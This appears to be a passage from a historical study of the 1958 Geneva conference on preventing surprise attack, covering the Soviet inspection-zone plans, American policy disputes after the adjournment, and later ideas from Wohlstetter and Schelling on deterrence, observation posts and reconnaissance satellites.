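Soviet spokesmen also stressed the danger of an accident, particularly one involving American bombers on patrol. The argument made good propaganda, but Soviet officers also made it in private. Krasnov (1977), a Soviet colonel, wrote *Reconnaissance to Prevent a Surprise Attack* in 1962 for a secret Defence Ministry journal, and the CIA circulated the translation in 1977. He warned that missiles standing ready to fire, regular flights with nuclear weapons and bombers taking off on misread radar signals had made it possible for war to begin through miscalculation or a crew's mistake. He considered an accidental start one of the likely forms of surprise attack. The European zone would have done little about the bombers themselves, since photographing West German airfields could not stop an aircraft over the Arctic from straying off course.

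A small zone also had practical advantages as a trial. The 82 posts needed about 500 to 650 officers from both sides combined, whereas the American science advisers thought comprehensive inspection would take tens of thousands of people. With this relatively small staff, governments could have found out whether reports arrived on time and whether the hosts interfered with the observers. Kistiakowsky's group had said in August that a limited zone might be useful for testing inspection methods and building confidence, so the Soviet case was close to American advice on this point.

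The Far Eastern zone also rested on a fair principle, that each side should open an equal area. Stassen had objected that the April 1957 version would open 32 per cent of the Soviet Union and 77 per cent of the United States, but each share comes to about 7.2 million square kilometres. The Americans wanted each side to open an equal share of its territory, though neither rule took account of military value. In a 1957 memorandum published by the State Department, Stassen's delegation recognised "a certain validity" in the Soviet point that the Soviet Union had much more territory and very long frontiers.

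According to the radio talk, Moscow could accept flights over the whole of both countries at the final stage of disarmament, once governments had banned nuclear weapons, made large cuts in their armies and closed their foreign bases. Until then, the speaker said, the cold war had created too much mistrust for such flights to be realistic. That order makes military sense, because a country risks less by revealing its airfields after potential attackers have given up the weapons to destroy them.

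The Soviet timetable left a dangerous period in the middle of disarmament, because hidden weapons matter more as the agreed numbers fall. Governments would have had to make their deepest cuts before anyone could search the other side's whole territory from the air for weapons it had kept back. Soviet negotiators never had to explain in Geneva how they would deal with this danger, because the Western experts had no authority to discuss cuts.

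### Western objections

Foster dismissed the plan. According to the State Department, he told Dulles at their January meeting that one useful result of the conference was that the Soviet side had revealed its thinking by proposing "obviously inadequate inspection measures" in the 800-kilometre zone. The geography supports his judgment for warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, but not for warning of a war that began in Germany. His government, however, had sent him to Geneva mainly to deal with bombers and missiles.

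The choice of posts made the plan even less adequate. The Soviet proposals of 1955 and 1956 had included posts at airfields, but the posts in the 1958 statement were to watch only railways, ports and roads. Aircraft would still have photographed the airfields inside the zones, but an occasional photograph cannot show crews starting to load bombs at night, which a resident observer would see.

Western governments had already faced the problem of weapons' range when they considered the Rapacki Plan. Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin in January 1958 that freeing a small area of nuclear weapons could not mean much when, as Bulganin had written, the range of modern weapons "does not know of any geographical limit". In May the American ambassador in Warsaw, Jacob Beam, told the Polish government that its plan offered no balanced limits on military strength and accepted the continued division of Germany.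 Both objections applied equally to the steps attached to the November statement. A ban on nuclear weapons in the two Germanys would remove the American weapons that NATO relied on there but leave the Soviet Union free to fire at West Germany from Soviet territory.

The proposed cut in foreign armies was also less equal than it looked. An American division withdrawn from Germany to the United States would be more than 6,000 kilometres away, across an ocean. A Soviet division sent home could be stationed just inside the Soviet frontier, 860 kilometres from Helmstedt, and return by train in little more than a day. Observers at the control posts would at least have seen it returning. This is the best argument for joining the two halves of the Soviet plan, because watching the railways is much more useful once troops have withdrawn along them.

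A special inspection system in Germany also posed a political difficulty. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Western Foreign Ministers Meeting* records the argument that such a system would discriminate against Germany and give it a special status within NATO. It would probably also force the alliance to withdraw important kinds of defence installation from the area. The argument held that inspection over a wide area would be acceptable, and the telegram mentions the 1957 proposal, which would have reached 60° East, in the Urals. West German voters would be less likely to feel singled out if inspectors were also working in Kiev and Moscow.

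On 10 November, as the conference opened, Khrushchev announced that the occupation of Germany must end and that West Berlin must become a free city. A formal note followed on 27 November, the day before the delegates in Geneva received the Soviet plan. If the West refused a German peace treaty, Moscow would sign one with East Germany and treat any attack on East Germany as an attack on the Soviet Union. Clemens and Griffiths see the proposals for zones and troop withdrawals as part of a campaign to make the West accept the existing order in Eastern Europe, leave Berlin and give up rearming West Germany.

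They probably were part of such a campaign, but the Berlin note also made a clash in central Europe more likely, which made observation there more useful. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Clemens and Griffiths quote, thought the Soviet proposals showed a real fear that Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. He believed Moscow was willing to let foreigners through the Iron Curtain to prevent this, and so to "pay a price, though not a high one".

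Dulles told Foster and the other advisers in January that some kind of zone in the middle of Europe might conceivably be acceptable in exchange for the reunification of Germany. So he did not rule out a zone on military grounds, but Moscow offered one as part of a settlement that accepted Germany's division.

### What the CIA had forecast

Little in the statement should have surprised the American delegation. In its paper of 9 September, the CIA said the Soviet side would almost certainly revive its proposal for a zone 1,600 kilometres wide in central Europe. It expected the Soviets to demand that nuclear weapons be kept out of the area and to prefer fixed posts to mobile observers. It also anticipated their main arguments for the zone, including that it would be the easiest place to install an inspection system and the best place to test one.

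The analysts were also right about airfields, although they found the Soviet record confusing. In October 1957 Khrushchev had told the American journalist James Reston that posts to watch obsolete aircraft were pointless. At other times Soviet officials said that airfields could be included at a later stage, which suggested that they were more important than railway junctions. The analysts thought the Soviet side would postpone airfields until a trial elsewhere had succeeded, and missile sites until the end.

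The analysts were less accurate about the second zone. They thought Moscow might offer equal areas of Siberia and the western United States if the Americans brought up their Arctic zone again, and they doubted that it would go beyond its earlier offers except under pressure. The Soviet government put the Far Eastern zone into its plan anyway and added three new places to be photographed. None of the three was Soviet, so the analysts were more accurate about how far Moscow would open its own territory than about what it would offer overall.

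The analysts also thought the Soviet side was unlikely to propose much about the number and kinds of staff, because it probably did not see an inspection system as a real prospect. They thought it might offer some specific ideas about methods in the European zone. The statement's figures for posts and officers went a little further than this, but they were hardly a complete design. The figure of three or four officers per post, for example, left open who would run the radio.

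The European zone was easy to predict, since the Soviet Union had been offering versions of it for two years and Moscow radio described both zones on the opening day. Soviet motives were harder to judge. The CIA's analysts believed that Soviet leaders had no confidence that any amount of inspection could prevent a surprise attack, and had not decided whether they would want a system that could. They also thought Moscow would not give up an advantage it believed it had in long-range missiles. These motives would explain why it offered to open the railways to inspection first.

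### Did Soviet officers expect an army to mass first?

The railway posts have a more charitable explanation. Foster told Dulles that the Soviet experts in Geneva broadly accepted that ground forces would have to concentrate before a major surprise attack. If they meant it, they proposed placing observers where they expected to find the best evidence of preparations for an attack.

Two of the retired generals at the January meeting, Alfred Gruenther and Walter Bedell Smith, doubted it. Gruenther had been NATO's supreme commander, and Smith had been ambassador in Moscow and then head of the CIA. They said the experts sent to Geneva might believe it, but the people who made Soviet policy probably did not. Given Soviet achievements with missiles, they thought the argument was probably meant to avoid missile inspection.

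American intelligence had taken the Soviet view more seriously before the conference. In September its analysts wrote that the Soviets either feared a massed invasion or pretended to. In October the CIA wrote that the Soviet focus on railways and ports was consistent with a belief that large armies would fight even in a general nuclear war. It added that leaving out airfields and missile sites was a weak position for propaganda, so Moscow had some reason other than public opinion for sticking to it. Clemens and Griffiths likewise write that under Soviet strategy a nuclear surprise attack would need a massive follow-up by conventional forces, so the posts may have looked more effective to the Soviets than to the West.

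Soviet officers, many of whom had fought the German armies that invaded in June 1941, were not alone in thinking that a war had to end with soldiers on the ground. Eisenhower, who had commanded an invasion himself, made much the same argument to Kistiakowsky. According to Goodpaster's record of that conversation, Eisenhower also wondered whether a missile strike was a feasible way of making war, or only a way of destroying much of another country's strength. His agreement makes it hard to dismiss the Soviet argument as pretence.

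Yet the belief that an army must follow a nuclear strike does not imply that the army must gather beforehand. An attacker could fire its missiles first and start loading troop trains a day later, in which case observers at the junctions would report the mobilisation only after the war had begun. The posts would give warning of a nuclear attack only if the attacker wanted its army to advance as soon as the missiles were fired, and even then the Soviet divisions already in East Germany could have started without trains.

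The omission of airfields also counts against the charitable explanation. An officer who honestly thought that troop trains were the best sign of an attack would want posts at railway junctions, but that belief would give him no reason to keep observers away from bombers. The omission must have had another motive, most obviously the wish to keep military information secret. The experts could have been sincere about railways while their government welcomed an argument that kept inspectors away from its aircraft and missiles.

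By 1962 at least one Soviet officer, Krasnov, had abandoned the idea that troop movements would give an attack away. He wrote that an attack with the new weapons could begin from a peacetime footing, without rearranging any forces. Aircraft moving to forward airfields, troops moving towards the border or fleets leaving port would therefore no longer reveal the preparations. He wanted Soviet intelligence to rely mainly on intercepting radio messages and on radar that could detect missiles six to fourteen minutes before they crossed the Soviet border.

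Krasnov's article appeared in a secret journal and had no propaganda purpose, so it is good evidence of what Soviet officers were telling one another. It is weaker evidence about 1958, because he was describing American forces that, by the time he wrote, had missiles at fifteen minutes' readiness and some bombers permanently in the air, and because he was concerned with how an attack would begin, not with whether armies would have to finish it. American intelligence had by then reached a similar view about Soviet forces. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) gave "virtually no chance" of advance warning if the Soviet Union attacked with ground-launched missiles. Soviet experts could sincerely have held a view in 1958 that their army was teaching its officers to give up four years later.

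## December 1958 to July 1959: the adjournment and the dispute over why the talks failed

The conference stopped for Christmas on 18 December 1958, and the experts never met again. The N.Z. Press Association reported from Geneva that Kuznetsov told reporters on the last day that the West had turned the talks "into a means of preparing a surprise attack". He called the Western position completely negative. He said his side had wanted to continue without a holiday and, when the West insisted on one, had suggested meeting again on 5 January. The Western delegations refused to fix a date.

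When the conference adjourned, both sides said they hoped to resume soon, and the ten delegations agreed to report to their governments. Officials also described a general understanding that diplomats would use the break to agree on a frame of reference that would make another session worthwhile. This condition was sensible after nearly six weeks without an agenda, but it also allowed a government to keep the talks in recess by rejecting the other side's terms.

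### The January notes

On 10 January the Soviet government gave the American embassy in Moscow a note proposing that the experts meet on 15 January. It sent similar notes to Britain, France, Italy and Canada. In the text that Sobolev passed to the United Nations, Moscow blamed the West for the interruption and recalled that everyone had agreed to keep it as short as possible. The text left out the understanding about a frame of reference. It also described the purpose of the conference as drafting recommendations on "immediately practicable measures", although the formal title referred only to studying measures that might help. A Western government that accepted this wording would have conceded much of the argument about the agenda.

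Five days was very little time to bring ten delegations back to Geneva. Sobolev asked the UN to circulate the note on 16 January, after the proposed date had passed. The timing suggests Moscow mainly wanted to put the blame on record, though its earlier suggestion of 5 January had been practical enough.

No session took place on 15 January. Lodge, the American representative at the UN, sent the secretary-general his own note on the subject, dated 22 January. A few weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the American understanding was that the conference, when it stopped, had recognized that it needed revised terms of reference before it could meet again.

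This exchange probably explains why the U.S. Department of State, in its summary of the published papers, dates the suspension of the conference to 21 January, almost five weeks after the delegates went home. They had adjourned in December for a holiday without setting a date to return. Because 21 January falls between the lapsed Soviet proposal and Lodge's note, that is most likely when the Western governments turned the holiday into an open-ended suspension. By then, according to the same summary, the Western side was convinced that the Soviet side would never confine the talks to inspection, and that any future talks would have to consider disarmament measures as well.

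### Foster's report to Dulles

On 30 January Foster met Dulles and four outside advisers. The State Department record shows him arguing that the talks had not been futile just because they produced no agreement. He listed four gains:

- some useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking;
- the exposure of Soviet ideas about inspection, through the proposal for the 800-kilometre zone;
- complete unanimity among the five Western states, and an education for many of their experts;
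- a greater American appreciation of the value of inspection, whether partial or comprehensive.

Some of these claims were generous. The allies had endorsed a missile paper they could not fully check, and Kistiakowsky had come home more worried about inspection than when he left, which does not fit well with the claim of greater appreciation.

Foster thought the conference had produced useful intelligence, because learning what the Soviet government valued showed the United States where it might bargain. He had noticed how strongly the Soviet side felt about Germany, and how confident, even arrogant, it was about its missiles and economic growth. He admitted that this confidence could mean Moscow only wanted to keep the Americans talking while it gained strength. But he also thought some mutually useful agreement might be possible, and that the next ten to fifteen years looked bleak without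 one. Even many of the Defense Department officers on his staff now wanted to explore the possibilities.

Foster reported a consensus among the participants that more talks on a narrow technical basis would be useless. He wanted to explore arms limits together with inspection, and suggested analysing political schemes such as the Rapacki Plan. He said the Americans should be able to show that such schemes were unsound, while both sides learned what a sound measure would look like.

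Dulles said he was disappointed that the experts had made so little progress, because he had thought some agreement on the subject was possible. He did not expect governments to negotiate large arms cuts in detail until they had more confidence. He thought safeguards against surprise attack might provide it by assuring each side that the other was unlikely to strike. Dulles therefore still put inspection before disarmament, as Eisenhower had in 1955, but his representative at Geneva had concluded that the Soviet government would not discuss them in that order.

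### Secrecy as a military asset

Foster told Dulles that Soviet secrecy was not just a "psychopathic attitude toward the outside world" but a valuable military asset, because a hidden missile base was as safe as one hardened to withstand an explosion.

Suppose a country has 20 missile sites and its enemy has 40 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying an unprotected site. If the enemy knows where all 20 sites are, it can fire two missiles at each, and only about five will survive. If it has found only six, at least 14 will survive. To save 14 sites when the enemy knows all 20 locations, the country would have to fortify the sites enough that each missile had only about a one in six chance of destroying its target.

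Once inspectors found the sites, secrecy would no longer protect them, though concrete still would. The United States was already working to make its own bombers and missiles less vulnerable by dispersing them, hardening their bases and shortening their reaction time. The same inspection system would therefore have reduced the Soviet Union's security more than that of the United States, even if both sides had opened the same number of bases.

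This explanation accounts well for the Soviet experts' refusal to discuss missiles and for the absence of airfields from their list of control posts. It does less to explain why Moscow asked for the conference, or why it had accepted test-detection stations on its own territory in August. It also fits badly with the Soviet demand for disarmament. A cap on missiles would have required a more thorough search for hidden launchers than the Western experts were proposing, so combining arms limits with inspection would not have protected Soviet secrets. If secrecy was the main obstacle, the talks would have deadlocked on another agenda item even if the American instructions had been broader.

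### The American instructions

Foster said his instructions had kept the talks narrow. Under the October compromise he could have asked Dulles, McElroy and Killian for permission to discuss limits on forces, but he mentioned no such request in his account to Dulles. Because of the restriction, nobody found out which disarmament steps Moscow really required, although it had narrowed its demands considerably by 28 November.

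Even with broader instructions, Foster would have had little to offer. The Joint Chiefs pointed out in March that American disarmament policy contained no limits on the combat readiness, deployment or operation of forces. These were among the limits Kistiakowsky's group had thought an effective safeguard would need. The delegation's instructions were narrow partly because the government had not decided what it wanted beyond inspection.

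The instructions also bound only the Western side. Kuznetsov could have let his experts discuss cameras and control posts for a few weeks before returning to disarmament, much as Soviet scientists had done at the test-detection conference.

### Whether the subject could stand alone

Killian had warned before the conference that surprise attack could not be treated as a technical subject, and the Soviet government had said the same for its own reasons. He returned to the point on 31 March 1959 in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*. He thought a system for monitoring nuclear tests would probably be simpler and easier to achieve than one for surprise attack. American scientists had studied test monitoring more, and governments were under pressure from world opinion to agree on it.

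Killian also described how weapons were becoming faster and more complicated, which made human and mechanical errors more likely and left less time for careful judgment. Inspectors could report what missile crews were doing, but they could not change this trend. Killian concluded that military technology alone would never produce a stable balance and that the United States urgently needed some form of arms limitation, provided it did not weaken the country relative to the Soviet Union.

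Inspection by itself was still a possible subject for an agreement. In April Killian sent Herter a memorandum in which the President's Science Advisory Committee drew on its experience of preparing for the conference and taking part in it. The scientists arranged possible agreements by ambition:

| Kind of agreement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Partial inspection | Inspectors cover only a zone, one military activity, or use only one method, as under Open Skies |
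| Comprehensive monitoring | Inspectors may work anywhere, though with some limits on what they may see |
| Partial arms limitation | Governments limit certain weapons or activities, with monitoring |
| Comprehensive disarmament | Governments reduce their forces generally |

The scientists thought partial inspection might be worth having even if it failed to give warning of an attack, because it could build mutual confidence and let governments practise inspection in an unfriendly country. By that standard, the experts in Geneva could have discussed a trial zone without settling anything about disarmament, as long as nobody expected the zone to protect them from a massive nuclear attack.

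Governments also negotiated subjects separately when they wanted an agreement enough. In October 1958 Quarles had insisted on tying a test ban to progress on disarmament. On 12 January 1959, two days after the Soviet note about surprise attack, Eisenhower wrote to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreeing to drop that condition, according to the State Department's list of documents. The Soviet government could have dropped its own condition for surprise attack in the same way, but it evidently did not think inspection alone was worth accepting.

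### Berlin

The Berlin crisis cannot have caused the deadlock. The delegations disagreed about the agenda from 10 November, the day Khrushchev announced that the occupation of Berlin must end, and Moscow had linked surprise attack to disarmament since July.

The Berlin crisis helps to explain why there was no second session. At the January meeting Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, doubted that the Americans could reopen the talks on Foster's broader basis while the situation in Berlin and Germany was so critical. He had found many European businessmen sympathetic to the Rapacki Plan. If the talks could cover limits on forces, they would soon cover forces in Germany, just as Khrushchev was demanding that Western troops leave Berlin. Dulles replied that American studies could take this into account and concentrate on German and European security.

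The Western governments no longer had the unanimity that Foster had praised. At the beginning of March, less than eleven weeks after the adjournment, Macmillan ended a visit to Moscow by publicly agreeing with Khrushchev that their governments could usefully study limits on forces and weapons, together with inspection, in an agreed area of Europe. The Western experts had had no authority to discuss such limits and inspection together. *Chronology of Developments in Connexion with Berlin, Germany and Disarmament* (1959), a confidential United Nations paper, gives the text of the two leaders' statement and describes the reaction in other capitals.

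France and West Germany were reportedly dismayed. They would accept thinner forces in central Europe only as part of real progress towards reunifying Germany, because otherwise the arrangement would help make the division permanent. To meet the German objection, the British suggested drawing the area so that its edges did not follow any national border, which would make it harder to say that the plan singled out one country. After Macmillan met Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, in Bonn, the German spokesman said that the inspected area would have to include Soviet territory. Later reports added that the two leaders wanted foolproof inspection and no change in the military balance, and had ruled out the Rapacki Plan.

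These were the main issues of the surprise attack conference, but prime ministers and foreign ministers were now handling them. On 2 March the Soviet government proposed a summit on a German peace treaty, Berlin, European security and disarmament, according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The American reply of 26 March, described in a later *Editorial Note* in the same collection, proposed that the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers meet in Geneva on 11 May. Once the two sides had agreed to discuss Germany there, neither had much need for ten delegations of experts to discuss technical details such as railway junctions.

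### Low expectations

Herter and the CIA's analysts had expected little from the conference, which may help explain the poor preparation. But Dulles was disappointed, so at least one of the people in charge had hoped for more. Killian told Eisenhower afterwards that the conference had shown the weakness of hurried work by temporary groups.

Pessimism also did not stop the two governments from continuing the nuclear test talks. In January, according to the U.S. Department of State, Dulles thought there was less than one chance in a hundred that the Soviet Union would accept the controls the United States considered necessary. When the negotiators recessed in March, they agreed to return on 13 April. Dulles wanted any breakdown to result from Soviet unreasonableness about controls, because people around the world were worried about fallout and would blame whichever government walked out. Few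 people were demanding a treaty on surprise attack, so the Western governments could leave those talks in recess with much less political damage.

McElroy also had less reason than Kistiakowsky to worry about warning. In March, after a National Security Council meeting on Berlin, he virtually ruled out a Soviet surprise attack "even with missiles", because the complicated preparations would give the United States advance notice. The Soviet experts had made a similar argument in Geneva, that an attacker would have to gather an army first. McElroy may only have been trying to calm the public during a crisis. If he meant what he said, he had little reason to accept limits on American bombers in return for a better warning system.

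### The study that replaced the talks

The State Department wanted to prepare for another session, and Dulles proposed a group to study surprise attack and the related disarmament proposals. By 23 January, two days after the date given for the suspension, the Defense Department had asked the Joint Chiefs to comment on his proposal. *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (Twining, 1959) contains their answer, sent on 2 March. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, signed it for the Chiefs, although General Nathan Twining was their chairman.

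In the autumn the Chiefs had wanted to keep limits on forces out of the talks because they were disarmament. They now argued that surprise attack was only one part of disarmament, so the government should first review the whole subject. They complained that the government had taken four items out of the Western package of August 1957 (the Arctic zone, outer space, nuclear tests and the surprise attack talks) without checking whether the policy still made sense. The complaint was fair, because a limit that makes a surprise attack less likely can still weaken a country in other kinds of war, and a group that studied only surprise attack might miss this.

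But the Chiefs' own terms of reference would have ruled out limits on readiness, the most important question, before the study began. The group would have to stay within existing policy, which contained no such limits, and could examine them only to prepare arguments against them. Every American proposal would have to preserve at least the country's current military position relative to the Soviet bloc. If Foster became chairman, a senior officer would direct his staff, and if he was unavailable, an officer would run the whole study.

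In the same paper, the Chiefs made a more promising suggestion, that the group look for disarmament measures that inspectors could verify, apply them first in limited areas where friction existed or was likely, and then enlarge those areas step by step. The Soviets had used much the same reasoning to argue for starting in central Europe.

On 17 March Eisenhower asked Herter what had happened to the surprise attack negotiations. According to the State Department's record, Herter answered that he wanted more studies as a basis for going forward, but that the Defense Department preferred to have the established agencies make them rather than the Geneva group. The Defense Department may have been wary of the group because so many of its members, including officers, had come home in favour of discussing limits. Eisenhower asked for a memorandum, then said that any agreement would be valuable if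 it gave each side the right to inspect, "even if it is a tiny thing like withdrawal from a twenty-mile zone".

Herter, Quarles, Irwin and Farley met on 7 April to settle the matter. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Farley argued for a separate study because the talks were formally in recess and the government had to be ready if they resumed. Quarles wanted a general review of disarmament policy. Herter had come to agree that the country needed one, but said the State Department lacked the officers and the money. This was one reason the department had been so keen to use Foster, who was interested in continuing the work. Quarles offered to help find money for outside consultants and suggested that the review could look at surprise attack early. Herter then proposed drafting terms of reference for the general review.

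In the memorandum of 18 April, the President's scientists wrote that relying on a new temporary group for each conference put the United States at a disadvantage. They wanted a more permanent, trained staff that could work out detailed combinations of measures and timetables for introducing them, much as engineers design a weapon system from its parts. The same staff could then advise the negotiators on the spot, which would matter most if the Soviet Union made serious proposals.

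Gordon Gray, the national security adviser, saw no point in starting the review unless the Defense Department was serious about it "not only at top level but at military level", according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum for the Record*. Gray suggested beginning with a National Security Council meeting that the Chiefs would attend. He also thought two of the draft questions were too far-reaching to answer definitely.

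*Terms of Reference for Disarmament Policy Review*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the resulting instructions for a joint study by the two departments. These called for recommendations on everything from regional limits to the UN's role in enforcing radical disarmament. They directed the study's head to give priority to agreements that might reduce the danger of surprise attack or unintentional war, but gave the deadline as "April (?), 1960". The American government would therefore have no new position on surprise attack until the following spring at the earliest. By July 1959 the Christmas recess had lasted seven months and was effectively permanent.

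Surprise attack lost its priority. Thomas Gates, who had by then succeeded McElroy as Secretary of Defense, sent Herter a contents list for the finished study that put "Surprise Attack and Unintentional War" at the end of a long section, after Soviet and allied proposals, China and inspection (*Letter From Gates to Herter*). The study also rejected immediate negotiations to stop testing long-range missiles, and Twining reminded Gates in 1960 that the Chiefs supported this decision (*Memorandum From Twining to Gates*). The scientists kept pressing for a permanent staff, and Kistiakowsky repeated their recommendation for an arms control office whose director would answer to the President (*Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*).

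### Suri and the search for a technological solution

The historian Jeremi Suri gave the conference its best-known interpretation in a 1997 article in the journal *Diplomatic History*. His title places the conference within "America's Search for a Technological Solution to the Arms Race" and presents it as a challenge to "Eisenhower revisionists", historians who had rejected the old picture of Eisenhower as a passive president and argued that he had directed policy firmly from behind the scenes. Suri argues that American leaders looked to technology to solve a problem that needed a political bargain, and that Eisenhower did not provide the leadership to change course.

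The official American approach to the conference fits this description. So does Open Skies, which proposed aerial photography when the two sides could not agree on disarmament.

The scientists, however, had less faith in a technical solution than almost anyone else involved. Killian told Eisenhower in March 1959 that technical factors were probably less important than political ones, consistent with what he and Kistiakowsky's group had said before the conference. The Joint Chiefs and Quarles pushed hardest for a technical agenda because they wanted to keep limits on American forces out of the discussion. An agenda confined to inspection did this whether or not inspection worked.

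Suri's judgment of Eisenhower has more support in the documents. Goodpaster's notes show that Eisenhower had doubted the value of a purely technical study since the summer of 1958, yet he left his departments to settle the delegation's instructions between themselves. When Herter told him in March 1959 that the Defense Department was holding up the study that might have led to a broader proposal, he asked for a memorandum and turned to the arrangements for Macmillan's visit to Camp David.

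## 1959 to 2026: how observation of military forces came to be agreed

While the surprise attack conference remained in recess, the American strategists Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling published arguments that shifted attention from warning time to the question of what would make striking first pointless. Kistiakowsky's working group had reached the same question in August 1958.

### Wohlstetter and the force that survives

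Wohlstetter directed studies of air power at RAND and had advised the American delegation in Geneva. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), he disputed the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. An attacker chooses when to strike and can aim first at the other side's retaliatory force.

The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a country with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. A surviving crew would still have to receive the order, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences and destroy a target whose people might be in shelters. Spreading bombers over more bases did not solve the problem cheaply, because one missile costing $16 million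 could destroy a squadron costing $500 million over five years.

When Gromyko complained about American bombers in April 1958, the United States replied that a government worried about surprise attack would accept aerial inspection. Wohlstetter called this case for Open Skies absurd, because a camera at 40,000 feet cannot show what a missile crew intends or where a training flight will end. He thought some inspection and arms limitation might still help, but that the better each side protected its retaliatory force, the less would depend on any agreement.

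Wohlstetter admitted that protecting weapons by keeping more of them on alert and moving them about made an accident more likely, and he warned against dismissing Soviet complaints about this as propaganda. RAND's longer version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argues that a protected force gives both powers more reason to guard against accidents, since neither has to fire quickly.

The United States acted on this reasoning. Its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Air Force began putting Minuteman missiles in underground silos in 1962. These weapons probably did more to reduce the temptation to strike first than any agreement of the 1960s.

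### Schelling's spiral

In the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two rational governments into a war neither wanted. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) opens the same discussion with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

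Schelling illustrated the problem with an example in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, a mistake or a mechanical fault, and both sides know that chance. If that chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

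| Chance that the other side attacks anyway | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The tipping point is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise, here 50 per cent. Below it, each side waits and knows that the other will too, so further rounds of "he thinks I think" change nothing. Above it, one side attacks out of fear, and the other, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Schelling found that fear between calculating players either makes no difference or makes war certain, rather than building up gradually.

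The tipping point depends on how much a side gains from surprise. If a successful surprise is worth 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of attack is enough to set off a war. If protection or warning makes surprise succeed only half the time, its value drops to 0.45 and the tipping point rises to 55 per cent. A government can therefore gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

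Fear does build up once warning systems enter the model, because they make two kinds of mistake. They can miss a real attack, or they can take a flock of birds for one. The spiral then runs as follows:

1. A government decides that an attack has become more likely.
2. It orders its forces to respond to weaker evidence, so that they are less likely to miss a real attack.
3. Weaker evidence brings more false alarms, any of which might launch its own bombers.
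4. Its rival now faces a greater danger of attack by mistake, and lowers its own standard of evidence.
5. The first government is in more danger than when it started, and adjusts again.

Whether the spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year for reasons of its own, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances then settle at 2 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 10 per cent, and if each adds all of it, they keep growing. Nobody could measure these quantities in 1958, and nobody can now, so the model can show which measures help but not how much.

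Schelling also found a weakness in the missile cap that Zacharias's panel had favoured. A cap protects bombers on their airfields, but when the targets are also missiles, it reduces the number of targets as well as attackers. He assumed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a country with 200, more than 800 against a country with 400, and more than 2,400 against a country with 800. Cheating is therefore harder when both sides have many missiles, which is a problem for anyone hoping to disarm by steady reductions.

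He shared Kistiakowsky's worry about what inspection could expose. A hurricane had once put a large part of the American B-36 bomber force out of action, and he thought it better that no foreign inspector had been in a position to report it at the time. But he separated two uses of inspection that the delegations in Geneva had mixed together. Inspection can catch a government that is secretly preparing an attack, or it can help a government prove that it is not preparing one. The second use requires much less intrusion because the inspected government wants the inspection to work. Most of the measures that Europe later adopted were of this second kind.

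### Satellites take over the counting

The joint State and Defense disarmament study headed by Charles Coolidge, on which Gates sent Herter comments in early 1960, took a similar position. It advised the United States to make its retaliatory force highly invulnerable before negotiating any limits on it. For immediate negotiation, it proposed a limited inspection zone in Europe to guard only against surprise ground attack. American advisers had thus come to accept this purpose, which the zone the Soviet Union proposed in November 1958 had suited best.

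Meanwhile, the United States inspected the Soviet Union from the air without Soviet consent. Its U-2 spy flights over the country ended on 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down one of the aircraft. In August an American aircraft caught the first film capsule dropped by a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The large missile force that Kistiakowsky thought he had detected while in Geneva did not exist, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

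Film from orbit took days to reach an analyst, so it was nearly useless for warning, but analysts could still use it to count launchers. Kistiakowsky had wanted this kind of unhurried inspection. From 1970 American satellites with infra-red sensors could also detect a missile launch within minutes, so the United States no longer needed an observer with a radio beside the launching pad. But Killian's limit on warning time still applied.

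In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) had pointed out that a satellite could warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. He also suggested that arms control might come less from treaties than from each side holding back as long as the other did, as both were then doing with nuclear tests. The two sides came to accept reconnaissance satellites in this way. The Soviet Union tried in 1962 to have the United Nations outlaw them but gave up the following year, when it had its own. In 1972, in its first strategic arms agreements with the United States, it promised not to interfere with American satellites.

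### Posts, notices and a telegraph line

Control posts stayed on the agenda, now called observation posts. According to NATO's secret 1969 *Report by the Chairman of the Political Committee at Senior Level*, the United States suggested in December 1962 setting up posts separately from disarmament, and Britain submitted a paper in March 1964 on how they would work. Moscow refused both times. It argued, much as it had in 1958, that without simultaneous disarmament the posts would serve espionage and would not make war less likely.

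The United States also proposed in 1962 that governments give advance notice of large military movements. The proposal would have required no foreign observers, but the Soviet government rejected it on the same ground and added that a government could use such notices to deceive.

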